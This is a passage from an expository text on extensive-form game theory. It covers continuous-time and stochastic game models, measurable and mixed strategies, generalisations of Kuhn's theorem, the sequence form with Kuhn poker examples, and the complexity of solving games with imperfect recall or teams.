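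Researchers who study differential games, where players continuously steer a system that obeys a differential equation, usually allow only strategies for which the equation has exactly one solution. Rapsch objects that this makes the availability of a choice depend on later decisions. I think the objection is sound. In the strategy that fits no play, each instruction is harmless on its own, since the player can play 0 or 1 at any node, and only the combination fails. If we ban the combination, whether she may play 1 now depends on what she would do at other moments, but a game tree is supposed to show what she can do at each node regardless of the rest of her plan.

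Rapsch's own proposal no longer treats chance as a player. Many models in economics and finance need random influences such as Brownian motion, whose paths are continuous but not constant over any interval. If plays must be piecewise constant, chance can't produce such a path by making moves.

A stochastic extensive form has a forest of trees instead of a single tree, one for each possible outcome of the random influences. A random draw selects the tree at the start, and the players gradually learn about the result. A player's choices may depend only on what she has learned so far. Rapsch shows that we can check separately for each result of the draw whether a profile leads to exactly one play, so the conditions on ordinary trees apply again.

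This solves the problem of chance, but players who react at every moment cause the same failures as before. In the dissertation *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability*, Rapsch considers stochastic extensive forms whose plays are paths of actions over time. These forms work if and only if time is essentially well-ordered. In a well-ordered set, every nonempty subset has a first member. The steps 0, 1, 2, … are well-ordered, and so are the times in long cheap talk, where one more moment follows infinitely many rounds. The real numbers from 0 onwards are not well-ordered, because there is no first time after 0.

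For real continuous time, the dissertation therefore offers a looser model, the stochastic process form. Its paths of action are limits of games in which strategies do determine outcomes, under a special notion of convergence that keeps track of accumulating reactions. Rapsch also extends the time axis to represent reactions that take no time. In the grid example, such a reaction is the 1 at time δ, which an ordinary limit loses. The new model has its own information sets, subgames and equilibria, but it is linked to a tree by approximation, so it doesn't restore the outcome map for continuous time itself.

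### Strategies without probabilities

Randomising can cause a different problem, even in a game with only two moves. Heymann and colleagues illustrate it with ultimatum bargaining. One player offers a share x of a pie, where x is any number from 0 to 1. The other sees the offer and accepts or rejects it. The game tree meets all the conditions above, so every grand strategy determines exactly one play.

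If the responder accepts exactly the offers in a set A, and the proposer draws her offer uniformly from 0 to 1, the probability of agreement should be the total length of A. This is easy to calculate when A is an interval or a few intervals, but some sets have no well-defined length.

To construct one, we put two numbers in the same group if they differ by a fraction, meaning a ratio of whole numbers, and let A contain exactly one number from each group. We then shift A by every fraction from 0 up to but not including 1, subtracting 1 from any result that is 1 or more. The shifted copies of A don't overlap, and together they cover the whole interval. We can list them in a sequence because we can list the fractions. If A had a length, every copy would have the same length, and the total would be 0 if that length were 0 and infinite if it were positive. But the total has to be 1, so A has no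 length. Mathematicians call such a set non-measurable.

If the responder uses this A, the event that the players agree has no probability. Each grand strategy still leads to one play, and the proposer still has a probability distribution over her offers. In a finite game, that would be enough to give a distribution over plays, but here it isn't. The expected payoffs don't exist either.

The usual remedy is to allow only measurable strategies. Heymann and colleagues do this by describing what each decision maker can observe with a σ-field, a collection of sets closed under complements and countable unions. The decision maker can tell, for each set in the collection, whether the actual situation belongs to it, and a strategy may depend only on such facts. For the responder they use the Borel sets, the smallest σ-field that contains all the intervals. He can still distinguish any two offers,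 but his answer can't depend on a set like A. Heymann and colleagues call this "approximate" perfect information.

The restriction is open to an objection like the one Rapsch raises for differential games. Accepting any particular offer is harmless, and only the pattern of all the responder's answers causes the problem. However, the restriction can be avoided here, because the problem arises only from the probabilities. When the players judge a strategy by its worst possible result instead of its average, Heymann and colleagues let the responder observe every subset of offers, which allows his strategy with A.

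### Aumann's mixed strategies

Restricting individual strategies isn't enough to define mixed ones. The responder still has one strategy for each Borel set of offers, and to put a distribution on these strategies, we would first have to choose a σ-field, which specifies the collections of strategies that have a probability. The responder's answer would also have to depend measurably on the strategy and the offer together, or the probability of agreement might again be undefined. No σ-field on the set of all his strategies meets this requirement.

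In his 1964 paper *Mixed and Behavior Strategies in Infinite Extensive Games*, Robert Aumann avoided the problem by defining mixed strategies without a distribution on the set of all strategies. He put the randomness in a separate probability space, like a roulette wheel that the player spins before the game. A mixed strategy is then a random variable that assigns a strategy to each result of the wheel. The only requirement is that the player's action depends measurably on the result and her information together.

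For example, the responder could draw a number w uniformly from 0 to 1 and accept all offers of at least w. He then accepts an offer x with probability x. If the proposer also draws her offer uniformly, they agree with probability 1/2. When they agree, he gets x and she keeps 1 − x, so his expected payoff is the integral of x², which is 1/3, and hers is the integral of x(1 − x), which is 1/6.

Heymann and colleagues use a version of this idea in which a player has a separate random number for each of her turns, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and independent of the others. Under a mixed strategy, her action on any turn may depend on all her random numbers. Under a behaviour strategy, it may depend only on the number for that turn. If she doesn't randomise, it depends on none of them.

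This changes what "independent" means for a behaviour strategy. The responder has one turn but infinitely many information sets, one for each offer. Under the definition for finite games, he would toss a separate coin for every offer, and the set of offers with heads would generally have no well-defined length. With one random number per turn, he uses the same w for every offer. This links his answers to different offers, but he receives only one offer in any play, so the links don't affect the outcome. Similarly, in Kuhn poker it didn't matter how a player's bluffs with a jack were linked to her calls with a queen.

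### Kuhn's theorem with a continuum of choices

Aumann proved that a player with perfect recall can replace any strategy that is mixed in this sense with a behaviour strategy. According to Heymann and colleagues, his theorem covers a player who chooses from Borel spaces and makes countably many moves, in the same order in every play. A Borel space is a set of options that is no more complicated, for the purposes of probability, than a set of real numbers. "Countably many" means that we can number her moves 1, 2, 3 and so on, perhaps without end.

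The formula from the finite proof, a ratio of weights, no longer works. When a player chooses from a continuum, each particular choice may have probability zero, and the formula then gives 0/0 almost everywhere.

Suppose a player names one number in the morning and another in the evening, when she still remembers the first. Her mixed strategy is to first draw two numbers, v and w, independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. She then names their average in the morning and v in the evening. Each possible average has probability zero, but the distribution of v still depends on the average. If the average was 1/4, then v + w = 1/2, and v is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1/2. If it was 3/4, then v + w = 3/2, and v is uniformly distributed from 1/2 to 1.

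These conditional distributions take the place of the ratios. For a behaviour strategy, she draws the morning number m with the same distribution as before. In the evening she makes a fresh draw, uniformly from 0 to 2m if m is at most 1/2, and from 2m − 1 to 1 otherwise. The two numbers have the same joint distribution as under the mixed strategy. This construction uses perfect recall, because she has to remember m to know which interval to draw from.

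The proof by Heymann and colleagues follows this pattern. They find the conditional distribution of each action given what the player knows at the time, use a fresh random number to draw an action from it, and replace the original actions one by one in the order she takes them.

Schwarz (1974), in *Ways of randomizing and the problem of their equivalence*, took up the converse, that mixed strategies can do more when perfect recall fails. Heymann and colleagues describe a complication in infinite games. In a finite game, a player without perfect recall, like the woman with the key, has the same information after two different pasts. In an infinite game, her present information might distinguish all her pasts but still not let her recover them in a measurable way. She would then technically lack perfect recall without having forgotten anything in particular. Schwarz worked with a weaker version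 of perfect recall, and Heymann and colleagues prove the converse only for players who have the same information after two different pasts.

### Games without a tree

The theorem of Heymann and colleagues also differs from Aumann's in that it uses no tree. In their games in product form, a separate agent makes each decision, and a player consists of one or more agents. A complete description of what happens, called a configuration, lists the state of nature and every agent's action. Each agent has a σ-field that specifies what he can observe about the configuration, and a strategy assigns him an action based on what he observes.

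Since no order of moves is given, we can't follow a strategy profile from a root. We have to look for configurations in which every agent's action is the one his strategy prescribes, given the state of nature and all the actions. For a state of nature ω and actions u, this means solving the equations

u_a = λ_a(ω, u) for every agent a,

where λ_a is the strategy of agent a.

As in continuous time, there may be no solution, one or several, but here this can happen even with two agents and two actions. Suppose Alice and Bob each choose 0 or 1, and each can see what the other does. If each copies the other, both (0, 0) and (1, 1) are solutions. If Alice copies Bob while Bob does the opposite of Alice, there is no solution.

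Heymann and colleagues call a game playable if every strategy profile has exactly one solution in every state of nature. This condition combines (A1) and (A2). In a playable game, for example, an agent can't observe his own current action, because he could then plan to do whatever he sees himself doing, and any action would be consistent with that plan.

A playable game may still be impossible to play. In one example, Alice, Bob and Carol sit around a table with their eyes closed. Each stretches out either the left hand to the left or the right hand to the right. If two hands touch, the third person hears a clap. Each person's choice may depend on whether the other two clapped. Suppose all three plan to reach right if they hear nothing and left if they hear a clap. The only solution is that they all reach right and nobody hears anything. Every other combination of strategies also has exactly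 one solution. But the game can't start, because each has to wait for the other two.

Perfect recall prevents this difficulty among the agents of a single player. It requires that we can order these agents, in a way that may vary from one configuration to another, so that each agent knows what the earlier ones knew and did. Heymann and colleagues prove that in a playable game with perfect recall, no agent's information depends on what later agents of the same player do. The player's decisions therefore have an order in time, although this order is not an assumption of the model.

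They prove Kuhn's theorem in both directions for such games, with some technical conditions on measurability. The three versions for infinite games compare as follows:

| | What it proves | Number of moves | Order of moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann | Perfect recall is sufficient | Countable | The same in every play |
| Schwarz | Perfect recall is necessary, in a weaker form | Countable | The same in every play |
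| Heymann and colleagues | Both, with the restriction above for necessity | Finite | Can vary |

Heymann and colleagues assume for sufficiency that the player chooses from Borel spaces. For necessity, they assume only that the player chooses from a measurable set with at least two options.

Their sufficiency theorem is weaker than the finite one in one respect. It fixes the other players' strategies and nature's probabilities, then provides a behaviour strategy with the same distribution over configurations. It leaves open whether that strategy would still work if the others played differently. In a finite game, a single behaviour strategy works whatever the others play.

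None of these theorems covers a player who acts at every moment of continuous time, because she makes uncountably many moves. Product form can describe such a player, since Heymann and colleagues allow any set of agents in the basic model. But their proof replaces her actions one at a time, and in continuous time there is again no next action to replace.

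## Replacing lists of strategies with sequences of choices

Game theorists rarely list strategies to solve a finite game, because the lists get too long. A player with k information sets and two choices at each has 2ᵏ strategies, so 20 information sets give over a million.

Switching to reduced strategies shortens the list only when a player's earlier choices rule out some of her later information sets. In the dollar game they do, and a player with twenty turns has only 21 reduced strategies. In an example from von Stengel's *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form*, one player makes one of twenty moves, and the other sees the move and answers left or right. The tree has only 61 nodes, but the second player has 2²⁰ strategies even after reduction, because none of her answers rules out another of her information sets.

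Behaviour strategies are much shorter, but they complicate the payoffs. If the captain in the penalty game takes the penalty with probability p and then shoots left with probability q, her expected payoff contains the product pq. Longer games have longer products, which makes it hard to find the best probabilities. Von Stengel (1996), in *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies*, proposed the sequence form, which replaces each of these products with a single variable.

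### Sequences and their weights

A sequence is the list of choices one player has made on the way to a node. It is empty, written ∅, if she hasn't moved yet. A player with perfect recall has made the same choices on the way to every node of her information set H, so H has a single sequence, s_H. If she chooses c at H, her new sequence is s_H c.

Every nonempty sequence arises in this way, and each choice is the last entry of exactly one sequence. A player therefore has one sequence for each of her choices, plus the empty one. If she has k information sets with two choices at each, she has 2k + 1 sequences, or 41 when k = 20.

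The captain has five sequences: ∅, a, b, ac and ad. There is no sequence bc, because she doesn't shoot after handing over the ball.

Each sequence s gets a weight x(s), the product of the probabilities of its choices. The weights must satisfy three conditions:

- x(∅) = 1.
- No weight is negative.
- At every information set H of the player, the weights x(s_H c) for all choices c in F(H) add up to x(s_H).

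For the captain, the last condition gives x(a) + x(b) = 1 and x(ac) + x(ad) = x(a). Her original mixed strategy gives a and b weight 0.5 each, ac weight 0.4 and ad weight 0.1. The mixed strategy we got by converting it to a behaviour strategy and back has the same weights because the two are equivalent.

To read off a behaviour strategy, we divide:

β(c) = x(s_H c) / x(s_H).

This is the ratio from the proof of Kuhn's theorem, so the captain again shoots left with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Any probabilities work where x(s_H) = 0.

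Multiplying these ratios along a sequence gives the sequence's weight. So any numbers that satisfy the three conditions are the weights of some behaviour strategy, and a computer can search through the weights without listing the strategies. Farina (2021) explains in *Representation of strategies in tree-form decision spaces* that the reduced strategies correspond one-to-one to the solutions in which every weight is 0 or 1.

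### Linear payoffs and linear programs

In a two-player game, let x(Z) be the weight of the sequence that player 1 follows on the play Z, let y(Z) be the same for player 2, and let π(Z) be the product of the probabilities of chance's moves. Player 1's expected payoff is

the sum of U₁(Z) × π(Z) × x(Z) × y(Z) over all plays Z.

Each term contains only one weight from each player. If we hold player 2's weights fixed, the payoff is a sum of player 1's weights, each multiplied by a constant, so it is linear in those weights. The same holds with more players. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) still uses this representation to study players who learn as they play.

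Linear payoffs let us solve two-player zero-sum games by linear programming, which maximises or minimises a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities. Suppose the captain's payoff is the probability of a goal, and the goalkeeper's is its negative. A shot to the left goes in only if he dives right. A shot to the right goes in every time if he dives left and half the time if he dives right. Her teammate scores half the time whatever the goalkeeper does.

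The captain wants the highest payoff v that she can guarantee against both dives. She maximises v subject to the conditions on her weights and

v ≤ x(ad) + ½x(b), if he dives left,

v ≤ x(ac) + ½x(ad) + ½x(b), if he dives right.

The best solution is x(a) = 1, x(ac) = 1/3 and x(ad) = 2/3, which guarantees 2/3. To see that she can't do better, add one third of the first inequality to two thirds of the second:

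v ≤ ⅔x(ac) + ⅔x(ad) + ½x(b) ≤ ⅔.

The multipliers 1/3 and 2/3 are also the goalkeeper's best probabilities of diving left and right. Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program whose solution gives such multipliers. In a zero-sum game, solving the dual gives the opponent's optimal strategy.

The goalkeeper has only two strategies, so two inequalities are enough. For an opponent with a million strategies, one inequality per strategy would bring back the long list. We can avoid this by calculating his best reply one information set at a time. For each of his information sets G, we introduce a number v_G, and for each choice c at G we require that

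v_G ≤ (player 1's payoffs from plays on which c is his last choice) + (the numbers for the information sets he may reach next after c).

The payoffs here include the factors π(Z) and x(Z). A similar inequality for the opponent's empty sequence limits v₀, player 1's guaranteed payoff, which we maximise. The program now has one inequality for each of the opponent's sequences instead of one for each of his strategies, and its size is proportional to the size of the game tree.

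Von Stengel recounts in *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games* (1999) that I. V. Romanovskii had already proved an equivalent result in 1962, but that English-speaking researchers overlooked it for decades. In 1992, Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo used sequence weights for one player but still considered complete strategies for the other.

If the game isn't zero-sum, a linear program is not enough. *Efficient computation of equilibria for extensive two person games* (Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel, 1996) instead uses a linear complementarity problem, which adds the requirement that a sequence can have positive weight only if it is part of a best reply. The size of this problem is also proportional to that of the tree, and an algorithm by Carlton Lemke finds an equilibrium. *Computing Normal Form Perfect Equilibria for Extensive Two-Person Games* (von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman)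 compared the sequence form with the reduced normal form in computational experiments and found that only the sequence form was practical for larger games.

### Counting in Kuhn poker

In Kuhn poker, we can count the first player's options for one card and then combine the three cards:

| | For one card | For all three cards |
|---|---|---|
| Information sets | 2: her opening move, and her reply if she checked and he bet | 3 × 2 = 6 |
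| Strategies | 2 × 2 = 4 | 4³ = 64 |
| Reduced strategies | 3: bet, check then fold, check then call | 3³ = 27 |
| Sequences | 4: bet; check; check, fold; check, call | 3 × 4 + 1 = 13 |

A strategy has to cover all three cards, so we count strategies by multiplying the numbers for each card. A sequence involves only one card, so we count sequences by adding the numbers for each card, plus one for the empty sequence. With a deck of thirteen different cards, the player would have 4¹³ = 67,108,864 strategies and 3¹³ = 1,594,323 reduced strategies, but only 53 sequences.

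Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* gives the first player 27 strategies, which are already reduced, and the second player 64. Each player has six information sets. The second player has one for each card after a check and one for each card after a bet, but he moves only once in a play, so none of his 64 strategies merge.

The reduced normal form therefore has 27 × 64 = 1,728 cells. Kuhn cut it down by hand to a table with eight rows and four columns, starting by ruling out obvious mistakes such as folding a king or calling with a jack. A table of sequences has 13 × 13 = 169 cells, and only 30 contain payoffs, one for each play.

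Kuhn found twelve basic optimal mixed strategies for the first player, and every average of them is also optimal. As behaviour strategies, they all reduce to a family with one parameter, γ, the probability that she bets with a king. She bets with a jack with probability γ/3 and, after checking with a queen, calls a bet with probability (γ + 1)/3. For every γ, she loses an average of 1/18 of a unit per deal against an optimal opponent.

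At γ = 1, her weights are:

| | Bet | Check | Check, fold | Check, call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Queen | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| King | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For each card, the weights of "bet" and "check" add up to 1 rather than 1/3, because the probability of getting that card is part of π(Z).

Two of Kuhn's twelve mixed strategies have exactly these weights, so the weights can't be used to tell them apart. One is the plan with the die, which links her bluffs with the jack to her calls with the queen. The other links those bluffs to folding with the queen.

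### Why forgetting makes games hard to solve

Without perfect recall, more than one sequence of a player's own choices can lead to the same information set. In the coin game, the player can arrive at her guess after "stay after heads" or after "stay after tails". If we wrote a separate condition for each of these sequences, she could put all the weight on guessing heads after the first and tails after the second. The linear program would then give her the payoff of a player who remembers the coin.

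The key game is less troublesome, because a player with A-loss recall can use mixed strategies to play as if she remembered. The linear program therefore still finds an optimal mixed strategy in zero-sum games where both players have A-loss recall. But division no longer gives a behaviour strategy, because it can produce different probabilities at nodes 1 and 2, which the woman can't tell apart.

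Koller and Megiddo proved in 1992 that computing a Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game with imperfect recall is NP-hard in general. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and no known algorithm solves all its cases quickly.

*Finding Equilibria in Games of No Chance*, by Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen, shows that even a single player in a game without chance can face a problem this hard. Her best strategy that uses no randomness is easy to find. We go through the plays, discard any that no grand strategy reaches, and pick the best of the rest. The difficulty comes from behaviour strategies, which let an absentminded player reach the discarded plays too.

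The proof turns a logic puzzle into a game. The puzzle has m clauses, where m = 2ʲ, and each clause places a condition on three variables that can be true or false. Deciding whether some assignment of truth values satisfies all the clauses is a standard NP-hard problem. In the game, the player first makes j pairs of left-or-right choices, all at one information set. If both choices in any pair are the same, the game ends and she gets 0. Otherwise, left-right stands for 0 and right-left for 1, so the j pairs select one of the m clauses. She then gives a truth value to each variable in that clause, knowing which variable she is deciding but not which clause she is in. She gets 1 if the clause is satisfied.

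Without randomness, she makes the same choice twice in the first pair and gets 0. If she goes left with probability p, her absentmindedness has the same effect as a chance move that picks a clause at random. She reaches each clause with probability (p(1 − p))ʲ, which is at most (1/4)ʲ = 1/m². With m clauses, her expected payoff is therefore at most 1/m, and she can reach 1/m only if some assignment satisfies every clause, in which case she can always do so. Anyone who could quickly decide whether she can get 1/m could also solve the puzzle.

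The best probabilities may even be irrational numbers. In another example from Hansen and colleagues, a player chooses left or right three times at the same information set. Three lefts give a payoff of −2, three rights give −1, and anything else gives 0. If she goes left with probability p, her expected payoff is −2p³ − (1 − p)³, which is highest at p = √2 − 1, about 0.414. By contrast, a linear program with rational coefficients always has a rational best solution if it has a best solution.

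Hansen and colleagues also prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player zero-sum game without perfect recall has an equilibrium in behaviour strategies, even if the game has no chance moves.

*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* gives the difficulty more precisely for timeable zero-sum games in which both players are forgetful. Finding the best guaranteed payoff is Δ₂ᴾ-complete with mixed strategies and Σ₂ᴾ-complete with behaviour strategies, which means that each version is among the hardest problems in its class. Δ₂ᴾ contains the problems that a computer could solve quickly if it could get instant answers to NP problems. Σ₂ᴾ, which is at least as large, contains questions of the form "is there a plan that works against every reply?"

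### Compact representations for teams

The same work offers a way to solve these games despite the difficulty, and the method also applies to teams that can coordinate only before the game. One of its examples shows how much coordination can help. Chance picks a bit, 0 or 1, and shows it to the first member of a team, who then publicly announces a bit. Her teammate and an opponent each guess the original bit, and the team wins only if the teammate is right and the opponent is wrong.

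Team members who randomise separately can win only a quarter of the time. They win half the time if they toss a coin together before the game to decide whether the one making the announcement will tell the truth or lie. Her teammate then always guesses correctly, while the opponent learns nothing from the announcement and is wrong half the time.

To find such plans, the paper turns the original game into a "belief game" with perfect recall. We can picture a coordinator who gives the instructions but doesn't see anything the player will later forget. In the coin game, the coordinator doesn't see the toss. The first instruction tells the player what to do after heads and what to do after tails, and the second tells her what to guess. The coordinator remembers the instructions, so if the first one was to stay only after heads and the player stayed, the coordinator can work out that the coin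 landed heads.

The belief game has the same solutions as the original, and standard methods such as the sequence form can solve it. But it can be exponentially larger. If a bridge player might hold any of ten hands and has two choices with each, the coordinator has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 instructions to choose from.

Much of this growth comes from repetition, because different lines of play can lead the coordinator to the same set of possible nodes. A tree contains a separate copy of the rest of the game each time. The "team belief DAG" keeps one copy and lets the paths meet there. (DAG stands for directed acyclic graph, a network of arrows without loops.)

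The size of both representations depends on the largest number of choices at an information set, b, and on the "information complexity", r, which measures how much a player can forget or how much teammates' information differs. If the longest play has d steps and the original tree has n nodes, the worst-case sizes are, up to a constant factor:

| Representation | Worst-case size |
|---|---|
| Belief game | bᵈʳ |
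| Team belief DAG | n(b + 1)ʳ⁺¹ |

For a tree with two choices at every decision node and ten steps in every play, n is 2,047. With r = 3, the bound for the belief game is 2³⁰, or about a billion, while the bound for the DAG is 2,047 × 3⁴ = 165,807.

The DAG still grows exponentially with r, and this dependence is probably unavoidable. Under the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture, no algorithm can solve even all one-player games in time equal to a function of r multiplied by a polynomial in n.

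To solve the games, the paper extends counterfactual regret minimisation from trees to DAGs. The method simulates repeated play of a game and adjusts the probabilities at each decision point separately. In a two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall, the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium, and after T rounds the error is at most proportional to their total number of sequences divided by √T. On benchmark team games, the DAG version was much faster than earlier methods when the information complexity was low.
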